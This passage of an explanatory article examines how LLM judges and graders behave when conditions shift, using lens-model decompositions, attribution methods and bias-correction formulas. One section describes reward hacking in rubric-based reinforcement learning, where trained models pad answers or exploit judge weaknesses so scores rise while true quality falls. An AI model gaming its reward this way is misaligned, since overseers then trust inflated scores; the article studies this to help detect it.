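If ρ is the correlation between quality and length, grader A's marks have a variance of .84 + .32ρ and a covariance with quality of .4 + .4ρ. In the second school these are .84 and .40, so A's achievement is .40 ÷ √.84 = .44. In the third school they are .68 and .20, so its achievement is .24. Grader B's achievement is .60 in every school, because length has no effect on its marks.

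| Grader A | ρ = .5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .60 | .44 | .24 |
| R_e, predictability of quality from length | .50 | 0 | .50 |
| R_s, consistency | .60 | .44 | .24 |
| G, matching | 1 | undefined | −1 |
| C, correlation of the errors | .43 | .49 | .43 |
| Truth force t | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Cue force b | .40 | .40 | .40 |

G is undefined in the second school because length predicts nothing there. In the third school, A gives the same credit for length as before, but long essays are now weaker than short ones. Someone who saw only the lens model figures might wrongly conclude that A had become erratic by then and had started to use length the wrong way round.

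Grader B's components also change across the three schools, although its achievement does not. Its R_s is .30, 0 and .30, and its C is .54, .60 and .54.

As with the narrow samples, the regression weights are stable only in their original units. If a researcher rescales A's marks to a variance of 1 in each school, both forces appear to rise from .40 to .44 and then .49, because the marks vary less from one school to the next.

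### What belongs to the judge

The raw truth force, the raw cue force and the amount of noise in the marks are properties of the judge. The environment determines cue validity, R_e, the spread of each cue and the correlations among cues. Achievement, cue use, R_s, G, C, indirect accuracy and all standardised weights depend on both the judge and the environment.

R_s is the easiest of these to mistake for a trait of the judge. In 45 field environments, Karelaia and Hogarth found a correlation of .52 between R_e and R_s, and concluded that people judge more consistently when the environment is more predictable. That may be true, but grader B would produce the same pattern without adapting. When length is the only recorded cue, B's R_s is always .6 times R_e, because length predicts B's marks only through its correlation with quality.

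Even raw weights carry over only if the rule is fixed and linear. A grader might add .8 to the mark for each standard deviation of length up to last year's average, and nothing for length beyond it. If lengths are normally distributed, half of last year's essays fall in the range where length counts, and the regression gives a cue force of .40, the same as A's. Under the same rule, if next year's essays are one standard deviation longer on average, only 16% fall in that range and the cue force drops to .13. If they are one standard deviation shorter, it rises to .67.

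Errors in the gold labels have a similar effect. With the label reliability of .8 used earlier, grader B appeared to have a cue force of .075 where length and quality correlated .5. The same calculation gives 0 in the second school and −.075 in the third. A board that did not correct for label error would think that B had switched from favouring length to penalising it.

### Five kinds of change

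Changes in the environment or the judge disturb different parts of the decomposition. The table assumes a linear rule and accurate gold labels.

| What changes | Lens model terms disturbed | Raw truth force and cue force |
|---|---|---|
| Cue validity | R_e, R_s, G and C | Unchanged |
| Spread of the cue | R_s | Unchanged |
| Correlations among cues | R_e, R_s and G | Unchanged if the researcher records all the cues |
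| A new, unrecorded cue that the judge uses | R_s and C | Distorted if the new cue correlates with quality or length |
| The judge's own rule | R_s, G and C | Changed |

A's cue use depends on the spread of the cue. If the standard deviation of length doubles from 150 to 300 words and its correlation with quality stays at .5, A's cue use rises from .60 to .78, and its achievement rises slightly, to .62. A still adds .40 for every 150 words, so it now adds .80 to an essay one standard deviation longer than average for its extra length.

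The correlations among cues must stay stable because they affect G. Suppose clarity and length predict quality with weights of .6 and .2, and a judge weights them .2 and .6. G is .60 if the two cues are uncorrelated, but .85 if they correlate .5, because each cue then partly stands in for the other. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compares five rules for choosing the better of two options from three cues. The rules performed more alike when the cues were more correlated or the environment was noisier. Two judges who look equally good on such items may therefore differ on other items.

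Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis found the opposite pattern, with G averaging .89 in environments with uncorrelated cues and .76 in those with highly correlated ones. The two results are compatible because the calculation holds one judge's weights fixed, while the meta-analysis compares different people doing different tasks.

Grader A might also respond to a new cue, adding .3 for each standard deviation in the number of headings. Last year's data could not reveal this, because no pupil used headings. If pupils begin to use them, mostly in longer essays (a correlation of .5), a regression on quality and length will estimate the force of length as .55 instead of .40. This assumes that headings are unrelated to quality among essays of the same length.

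The judge's own rule must stay stable, but it may change when a developer updates the model or rewords its instructions. People also change with practice. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, participants made 103 practice judgements on average, and the product of G and R_s rose by .20, or 39% of its initial level.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Researchers in machine learning usually sort these changes into two types. *Covariate shift* is a change in how often different inputs occur, as when next year's pupils write more long essays but essays of any given length are as good as before. *Concept shift* is a change in the outcome to expect from a given input, as when long essays used to be better than short ones and no longer are. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) counts a change as concept shift even if the expected outcome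 changes for only some inputs.

The same change can be concept shift or covariate shift, depending on what is treated as the input. For predicting quality from length, the three schools differ by concept shift, because lengths have the same distribution in each school but length predicts quality differently. For predicting a grader's marks from quality and length, the schools differ only by covariate shift. Good short essays are more common in the third school than in the first, but grader A would give such an essay the same mark, on average, in either. This is why the truth force and cue force carry over between the schools, while the lens model's terms have to be estimated again in each.

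### Sampling from the environment of use

Brunswik's solution was *representative design*, in which researchers sample the items to be judged from the environment where the judge has to function. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain that the items should match that environment in the number of cues and in their values, distributions, intercorrelations and validities. Brunswik preferred random sampling. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at 180 random moments and asked her to estimate the size of the object she was looking at.

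Brunswik objected to factorial experiments, which combine every level of one variable with every level of another equally often and so remove their natural correlation. A board that tested its graders on good and bad essays at every length would in effect be moving them to the second school. It would measure their truth and cue forces correctly, but it would find an achievement of .44 for A and .60 for B, although they do equally well on the board's own essays. A factorial set is therefore suitable for measuring a grader's weights, and a representative sample for measuring its achievement. Brunswik proposed separating the variables in the analysis rather than in the design, with techniques such as partial correlation, much as the truth-and-bias regression does.

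Hammond (1998) argues in *Representative Design* that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists applied this rule to participants but not to the things participants judged. Hammond describes studies in which 50 to several hundred people judged the traits of a single person, and the researchers then drew conclusions about how well people judge others in general. Testing fifty language models on one collection of essays has the same weakness.

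Experimental psychologists replied that situations were difficult or impossible to sample, and that they did not want to generalise beyond the laboratory. Hammond thought that recordings and computer displays were overcoming the first objection, but he saw an impasse on the second. Brunswik (1956), in *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, admitted that full representative design was "a formidable task in practice", and few researchers attempted it. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, 62% of the laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues, while every field study had some correlation among its cues.

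An examination board can easily draw a random sample of the essays it already has, but not of next year's, so it would have to draw a new sample each year.

### Attributing a drop in accuracy

If a grader does worse in a new school, the board will want to know whether the essays or the grader changed. The board can use the truth-and-bias model to answer this for total accuracy, which is the slope of the marks on quality and equals t + a·b. In these three schools, a equals cue validity.

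Grader A's slope is .60 in the first school, .40 in the second and .20 in the third. Cue validity falls by .5 between the first and second schools, so the slope falls by b times that change, or .4 × .5 = .2. The board could calculate this drop before A marked any essays in the new school, provided it knew the new cue validity. A larger drop would suggest that A's rule had changed or that an unrecorded cue was involved.

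However, the slope can stay the same even when accuracy falls. If pupils add random amounts of padding until the standard deviation of length doubles, the slope of A's marks on quality stays at .60, but A's achievement falls to .49 because the padding scatters the marks.

When the essays and the grader change together, part of the drop has no unique cause. Suppose an update lowers A's truth force to .35 and raises its cue force to .50, while cue validity falls from .5 to .2. The slope falls from .60 to .45. Of this, .05 comes from the lower truth force. The other .10 depends on the order of the calculation:

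- With the old cue force, the change in the essays costs .4 × .3 = .12, and the new cue force then adds .1 × .2 = .02.
- With the new cue force, the change in the essays costs .5 × .3 = .15, and the new cue force adds .1 × .5 = .05.

Both calculations are correct, so a board should report which order it used.

#### A method for any predictor

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend this kind of attribution to predictors of any form. They compare the old and new environments on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to items that are common in both. The change in average error then has three parts:

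1. the change from the old items to the shared items, using the old relation between inputs and errors;
2. the change from the old relation to the new one, on the shared items;
3. the change from the shared items to the new items, using the new relation.

The first and third parts are due to covariate shift and the second to concept shift. An invented example with essays in three length bands shows the calculation.

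| Length | Share of old essays | Share of new essays | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 0% | 20% | – |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Long | 0% | 50% | – | 55% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 25% | 45% |

Only medium essays occur in both environments, so they make up the whole shared distribution. Of the 20-point rise in errors, 5 points come from losing the easy short essays (30 − 25), 5 from worse results on medium essays (35 − 30) and 10 from adding long essays (45 − 35).

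The method requires some overlap between the old and new inputs, so it could not be used if no length occurred in both environments. Even with partial overlap, the third part is ambiguous. Nobody knows how the grader would have done on long essays under the old conditions, so some of those 10 points could reflect a change in the relation rather than in the mix of lengths.

With many inputs, researchers can't sort items into bands. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old items from new ones, and give more weight to items that are hard to classify.

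The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts employment from census data. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Concept shift appeared to account for 6.3 points of the drop, and the other two parts for 0.8 and 1.4 points. But the researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. A new model that included education, still trained only in West Virginia, was right for 70% of people in Maryland. A difference in an unrecorded cue can therefore look like concept shift.

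Two further tests used models trained on too many young people. When everyone in the training data was 25 or younger, 17.2 of the 17.4 points lost on the general population fell in the third part, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the three parts were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting when the first part is large and collecting new data when the third part is, but reweighting worked well in the second test even though the third part was the largest. They acknowledge that the division between the first and third parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

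The method also showed why a technique for handling shift had failed. Domain-adversarial training gives a model's internal features a similar distribution for old and new items. On satellite images, it reduced the covariate parts from 2.8 and 4.6 points to 0.3 and 1.5 but raised the concept part from about zero to 5.3, so the total loss hardly changed. The features' distributions had become similar, but their relation to the correct labels was no longer the same in old and new images.

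#### Choosing what to hold fixed

Cai and colleagues allow any set of recorded variables, including the true outcome, to replace the inputs. For graders A and B, the choice of variables determines the result. If each grader passes essays with a mark above 0, and essays of above-average quality deserve to pass, A is right 70% of the time in the first school and 64% in the second. The whole drop counts as concept shift if the board holds only length fixed, but as covariate shift if it holds both quality and length fixed.

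The second choice is more useful for checking the grader. With accurate gold labels, anything left in the concept part would mean that the grader's rule had changed or that the grader had used an unrecorded cue. However, the method compares only two environments at a time and applies only to errors that can be averaged over items, such as mistaken passes and fails. It does not apply to achievement, because achievement is a correlation.

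#### Later methods

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) measures how much the relation between inputs and outcome has changed between two datasets. One classifier predicts from the inputs which dataset an item came from, and a second uses the outcome as well. If the second does better, covariate shift can't account for all of the difference. In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, this measure and one other separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly, while the other eight measures tested did not. A board could use quality and length as the inputs and the mark as the outcome to find out whether its grader had changed, but the result would not show how much the change had reduced the grader's accuracy.

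*TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound on the change in error when a model trained on shifted data replaces another model. The bound has separate terms for the difference between the models and for covariate shift, but these terms don't measure how much each cause contributed to the total change.

For credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first checks whether changes in the mix of borrowers explain a model's decline, then attributes the rest to the model itself. As the Maryland example shows, this last step is risky because the remaining decline would also include the effect of any missing variable.

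Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, object that all such averages can hide serious harm to a minority. A model that is right for 85% of patients in one hospital and 83% in another may have become much worse for one group. Their method, SHIFT, has two stages:

1. It tests whether covariate shift or concept shift has raised the error in any subgroup by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance. The user also sets the smallest subgroup that matters.
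2. If so, it tests whether a shift in only one variable, or a few, could explain the damage across all subgroups.

A board could, for example, use the first stage to find out whether a grader with a stable average had become less accurate for learners of English. The second stage needs more caution because SHIFT flags a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to rule it out. With a small sample, many variables may be flagged only because there is too little evidence against them. Singh and colleagues leave a human expert to check which of them is the real cause.

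## What happened when conditions changed

Researchers use attribution methods to look for the cause of a drop in accuracy. In several recent studies, they already knew what had changed, so we can check whether the lens model or the truth-and-bias model would have predicted the result.

### From news texts to chat messages

Laubrock had suggested that fine-tuning helps a model judge authorship only if the training data contain valid examples of that judgement. To test this, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its developers' training data. Four of the five training versions also included 1,994 questions about German news texts. The human texts came from an Austrian newspaper, and Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B generated the others on the same topics.

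- *Background*: the 20,000 conversations alone.
- *Correct labels*: questions about who wrote each text, with the right answers.
- *Formality labels*: the same questions, but with the answer "AI" for the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts. These answers were right half the time.
- *Random labels*: the same questions with arbitrary answers.
- *Other task*: the same texts, with a yes-or-no question about their topic.

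The table shows the d′ of the models' answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Texts judged | Background | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −.30 | 4.28 | .11 | .13 | .04 |
| Newspaper segments | −.06 | 2.18 | −.35 | −.06 | −.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −.12 | 1.39 | .32 | .03 | −.03 |
| Chat messages | .04 | −.58 | −.29 | −.21 | .04 |

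After training with correct labels, the model ranked about 94 of 100 mixed pairs of newspaper segments correctly, but only about 34 of 100 pairs of chat messages. Two controls rule out simpler explanations based on learning to answer the authorship question with the two permitted words, which the model with random labels had also done, or on practice at judging these texts, which the model with the other task had also had. Neither control did well on the newspaper or textbook texts, and both did better than the correctly trained model on the chats.

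Laubrock then tested whether the model had applied its cues for news to the chats. He trained a probe on the base model's internal states to separate human from AI news, and used it unchanged on the chat messages. Like the news-trained classifiers from the Gemma 3 models, it ranked the messages in the wrong order (d′ = −.44). Its scores correlated .68 with the answers of the correctly trained model, but only .04 with those of the model trained on random labels. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the news also reversed on the chats (d′ = −.53). The reversal therefore comes from the texts, and anyone with labelled chats could have found it before training the model.

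The lens model predicts this result, because weights that match the cue validities in news can have a negative G in chats. It also predicts the direction of the formality labels' effect. The AI text was the more formal one in 70% of mixed pairs of textbook summaries, but in only about 40% of mixed pairs in the other two collections. Compared with random labels, the formality labels raised d′ by .29 on the textbook summaries and lowered it by .29 on the newspaper segments and .08 on the chats. Only the increase on the textbook summaries was larger than chance would explain.

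The success on newspaper and textbook texts could easily have misled a developer. The AI versions of these texts came from models that had written none of the training texts, so good results on both would have looked like strong evidence of general skill. Yet testing in these two new environments did not reveal the problem in a third.

The study used one small model and the same small set of human chat messages as before. Laubrock already knew that the chats reversed when he planned the comparison with the probe. His background training also did not reproduce the decline that followed the developers' fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that training labels can determine which way a model uses its cues, but not that they caused the original decline.

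### Exchanging the records of two sources

A judge may also face a cue whose reliability has changed. *What Counts as Evidence?* tested 13 language models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree. In one test, two sources reported opposite facts. One had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record and which report it favoured.

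The swap effect in the table is how far, in percentage points, the exchange moved a model's choices towards the source that now had the better record. These figures come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better source (%) | Swap effect (points) | Expected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 62 |
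| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 77 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 88 |

The benchmark does not define a correct answer for these choices, so it measures influence, not accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy that influence would produce if the records were a fair guide. In that case, when the two sources contradict each other, the one with the better record would be right in 7 cases out of 8. The cue's validity is the difference between the two sources' shares of correct cases, .875 − .125 = .75. Averaged over both arrangements, a model with a swap effect of D would be right in .5 + (.5 × .75 × D) of the cases. The part above .5 is indirect accuracy in the truth-and-bias model.

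All six models identified the better source almost perfectly, so a test of that ability would not have predicted these differences. A test with a known answer would not have revealed them either, because these models were right at least 96.8% of the time when the scenario included a trusted record of the true state.

Cue reliance also depended on the prompt. Restating the relevant facts raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. A board would therefore need to measure reliance again after rewording either the criteria or the task.

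#### Learning that a cue has changed

The models read a summary of each source's record, whereas people usually have to learn it from experience. *What Counts as Evidence?* cites Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), who found that people judge advisers by their past performance, update those judgements and adjust how much they rely on the advice.

Such a learner responds to a reversal faster when it gives old experience less weight. Suppose a behaviour has indicated honesty in 80% of 40 cases, as in the training phase of Street and colleagues' study, and then starts to indicate it in only 20%. A learner that weights every case equally needs another 40 cases, on average, before its estimate falls to 50%, while one that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome needs only about seven.

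The faster learner's estimate varies more in stable conditions, with a standard deviation of about .09, compared with .06 for an equally weighted average of 40 cases. Either learner interprets the behaviour in the wrong direction until its estimate crosses 50%, and G is negative until then.

### Replacing the judge

A board that replaces its grader with a newer version may get different marks for the same essays. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a reliable gain in accuracy only between the two smallest Qwen3 models, and only on two of the datasets. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most .022.

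| Share of correct judgements | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | .463 | .678 |
| Chatbot Arena | .625 | .688 |
| PandaLM | .779 | .769 |
| Judge's Verdict | .595 | .530 |

The gain was largest on LLMBar, which includes deliberately misleading answers. Replacing grader A with grader B would produce a similar pattern. Achievement would stay at .60 in the school where longer answers tend to be better, but rise from .24 to .60 in the school where they tend to be worse. Less reliance on surface cues could therefore explain the result, but so could being better at noticing mistakes.

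The bias tests give some support to the first explanation. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues' measure of bias from harmless padding fell from .547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about .13 for the MiniMax models. The share of verdicts that changed when the two answers were swapped fell from .320 to between .117 and .147. Some of this improvement may only mean that the better judges had fewer close decisions.

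Asking the same judge several times helped very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because it tended to repeat its errors. Repetition has a limit even when a judge's noise is new each time. Averaging many marks from grader A would remove the noise but not the credit it gives for length, so its achievement could not exceed .87, whereas grader B's could approach 1.

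#### Do newer judges prefer short answers?

Early studies found that language-model judges preferred long answers, but Lukassen and colleagues found that five models from 2026 penalised padding. This difference may not mean that the preference has reversed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) first reported a result that seemed to support a reversal, then corrected it.

Soumik showed five judges 50 answers, each paired with a version about 2.8 times as long that was mostly filler. Each judge's length score runs from −1, if it always prefers the shorter answer, to 1, if it always prefers the longer one. A similar score measures the preference for formatted answers over the same content in plain prose.

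| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +.44 | +.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +.40 | +.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +.24 | +.72 |
| GPT-4o | −.04 | +.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −.12 | +.68 |

The original analysis confused an answer's position with its length. The longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, so position could not stand in for length. After the correction, three of the judges clearly preferred longer answers, although one sentence in the revised paper still says that all of them preferred concise ones.

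Claude's −.12 is a difference of only six verdicts out of 50, which could be due to chance unless most of the other verdicts were ties. The study also has a single author, one model wrote all the filler, and the judges are now more than a year old. The results show that judges can differ in how they respond to length, but they don't establish a trend over time.

Soumik's tests of different prompts show more about what happens when a judge changes. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its agreement with human votes from .580 to .652 and lowered its preference for formatting from .68 to .49. A longer prompt, which combined reasoning with a rubric and was run twice, once with the answers in each order, raised agreement further, to .695, but the preference for formatting rose to .73. A developer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the longer prompt without noticing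 that the judge relied slightly more on formatting than it had with the original prompt.

### Writers that adapt to the judge

When a model learns from a judge's scores, the judge causes the items it scores to change, unlike in the earlier cases, where the items stayed the same or changed for unrelated reasons. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and noise. Training goes wrong when the score keeps rising because of the bias while true quality stays level or falls.

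Graders A and B show how this can happen. Suppose a writer learns only from its marks and first improves its essays' quality by one standard deviation. Grader A's marks rise by .4 and grader B's by .6. Improving quality further then becomes too difficult, but the writer can still pad its essays, which lowers quality by .2 for each standard deviation of added length.

Each standard deviation of padding raises grader A's mark by .4 − (.4 × .2) = .32 and lowers grader B's by .6 × .2 = .12, so a writer that learns from grader A will keep padding. After five standard deviations of padding, its essays are no better than at the start, but grader A's marks are 2.0 higher. If different writers have reached different stages, the longest essays are now the worst, so training has reversed the correlation between length and quality.

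A board could have predicted the direction of this change from grader A's cue reliance if it also knew that padding was easier than improving the argument. It could not have predicted the direction from grader A's achievement.

#### Evidence from training runs

The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the study found that training a model against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered its score from a second, "gold" reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when a language model gives the scores. On a set of medical questions unlike those used in training, an independent score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score on the training judge's scale kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

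In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent progress was false. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria. A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the judge credited. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate.

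Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated the share of these criteria that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. These three models formed a separate panel that played no part in the training.

| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
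|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science questions | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

This share could rise without any increase in false credits. If new false credits stay at 39 while new genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, the false share rises from 39% to 65%. However, Mahmoud and colleagues also report that training produced more exploitation of the same kinds, and that the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On an external medical benchmark, the model's score with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving at the end.

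The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred content that an answer had not stated, or accepted answers that were merely on the right topic. The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. Researchers could look for such weaknesses beforehand, for example by deleting one of two required facts from an answer and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

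A single error rate measured before training would have been a poor guide to the share of new credits that were false. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had credited 10% of all medical criteria wrongly, as judged by the panel's majority vote. The false share of new credits was far higher even at the first check, because most criteria don't change status between checks and errors make up a larger part of those that do.

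The panel also consists of language models, so it may share some of the training judge's errors, which the measure would not count. The strong judge did not fully solve the problem either. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges that did not use them preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less correct, concise and relevant. The criteria served as the gold label in this case, and they themselves relied on a surface cue.

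### Why an old correction can fail

If a judge's errors are known, it seems possible to subtract them. A common correction uses the judge's *specificity*, the share of truly failing items that it fails, and its *sensitivity*. In this literature, sensitivity means the hit rate, the share of truly passing items that the judge passes, and not d′. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge passes

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

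Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating prevalence from error-prone measurements. A judge with a sensitivity of .9 and a specificity of .8 passes 55% of essays when half deserve to pass. The correction gives (.55 − .20) ÷ .70 = .50, which is the true share.

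The correction also works when only the true pass rate changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) confirmed this in simulations, where the estimate remained unbiased as long as the judge's error rates stayed the same. But if specificity falls to .6 and the correction still uses the old value, the judge passes .45 + .20 = 65% of the essays, and the corrected estimate is (.65 − .20) ÷ .70 = .64. The true rate is still .50, so the correction reduces the error only from .15 to .14.

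Specificity can fall even if the judge does not change. Grader B, with its pass mark at the mean, correctly fails 70% of all below-average essays but only 63% of those within one standard deviation of the mean, so Grader B's specificity will drop if the weakest pupils stop taking the exam. A judge's threshold can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Laubrock told models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts were AI-written, their threshold for answering "AI" fell in 48 of 72 comparisons.

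#### Comparing two models with one correction

Assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every model is especially risky when researchers use it to compare two models. Suppose 55% of the first chatbot's answers are correct and 50% of the second's, but the second chatbot's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is .8 for the first and .7 for the second. Its sensitivity is .9 for both.

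| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | .55 | .50 |
| Share the judge accepts | .585 | .60 |
| Corrected with the first chatbot's error rates | .55 | .57 |

Applying the same correction to two chatbots can rank the worse one first. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, using biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The shared correction gave a confidently negative difference between the chatbots, although the true difference was positive. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was .38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only .09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

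The correction divides by J, so any mistake in the judge's error rates has a larger effect when the judge is weak. The unnoticed fall in specificity above caused an error of (.5 × .2) ÷ .7 = .14. With a J of .3, the same fall would cause an error of .33. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction. The lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough to justify sharing, because a real difference may go undetected in a small sample.

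#### Using fresh labels

People can mark a random sample of the new essays. Recent methods combine these labels with the judge's verdicts on the rest. One family, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the average human label in the sample and adjusts it for how the sample differs from the other essays:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other essays − judge's pass rate on the sample)

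If the sample happens to contain unusually good essays, the judge probably passed more of them too, so the second term lowers the estimate. The judge's errors affect both pass rates in the same way, so they cancel on average. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator that uses the human labels to convert each judge score into an expected human mark, then corrects the average for the remaining differences.

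These methods need labels from the new environment. The table shows the prediction-powered estimate, with λ = 1, that a board would get from old labels collected when the pass rate was .50 and the judge had a sensitivity of .9 and a specificity of .8.

| Change since the old labels | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .50 | .55 | .50 | .50 |
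| Fewer essays deserve to pass | .30 | .41 | .30 | .36 |
| Specificity falls to .6 | .50 | .65 | .64 | .60 |

With fresh labels, both methods would be right on average in every row, but their precision would differ. Suppose the judge's specificity has fallen to .6, people mark 200 of the new essays and the judge marks another 2,000. The average of the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of .035. PPI++ lowers this to .031, as if people had marked about 67 more essays. At the old specificity, the gain would have been equivalent to people marking about 164 more.

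If the board instead uses the 200 labels to estimate new error rates and applies the correction formula, the standard error is .061, which is larger than if it ignored the judge. The formula is useful mainly when a board can reuse error rates from elsewhere, which requires evidence that those rates still hold. A small sample can provide that evidence. If the old specificity is known precisely, 100 newly marked essays, half of them failing, would be enough to detect a fall from .8 to .6 more than 80% of the time.

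Fresh labels correct the estimated pass rate but don't change individual verdicts, so a pupil who passed because of padding still passes. They also can't remove a preference for length that the human raters share. If a model is still being trained on the judge's verdicts, its answers will keep changing, so the labels will need replacing as training proceeds.
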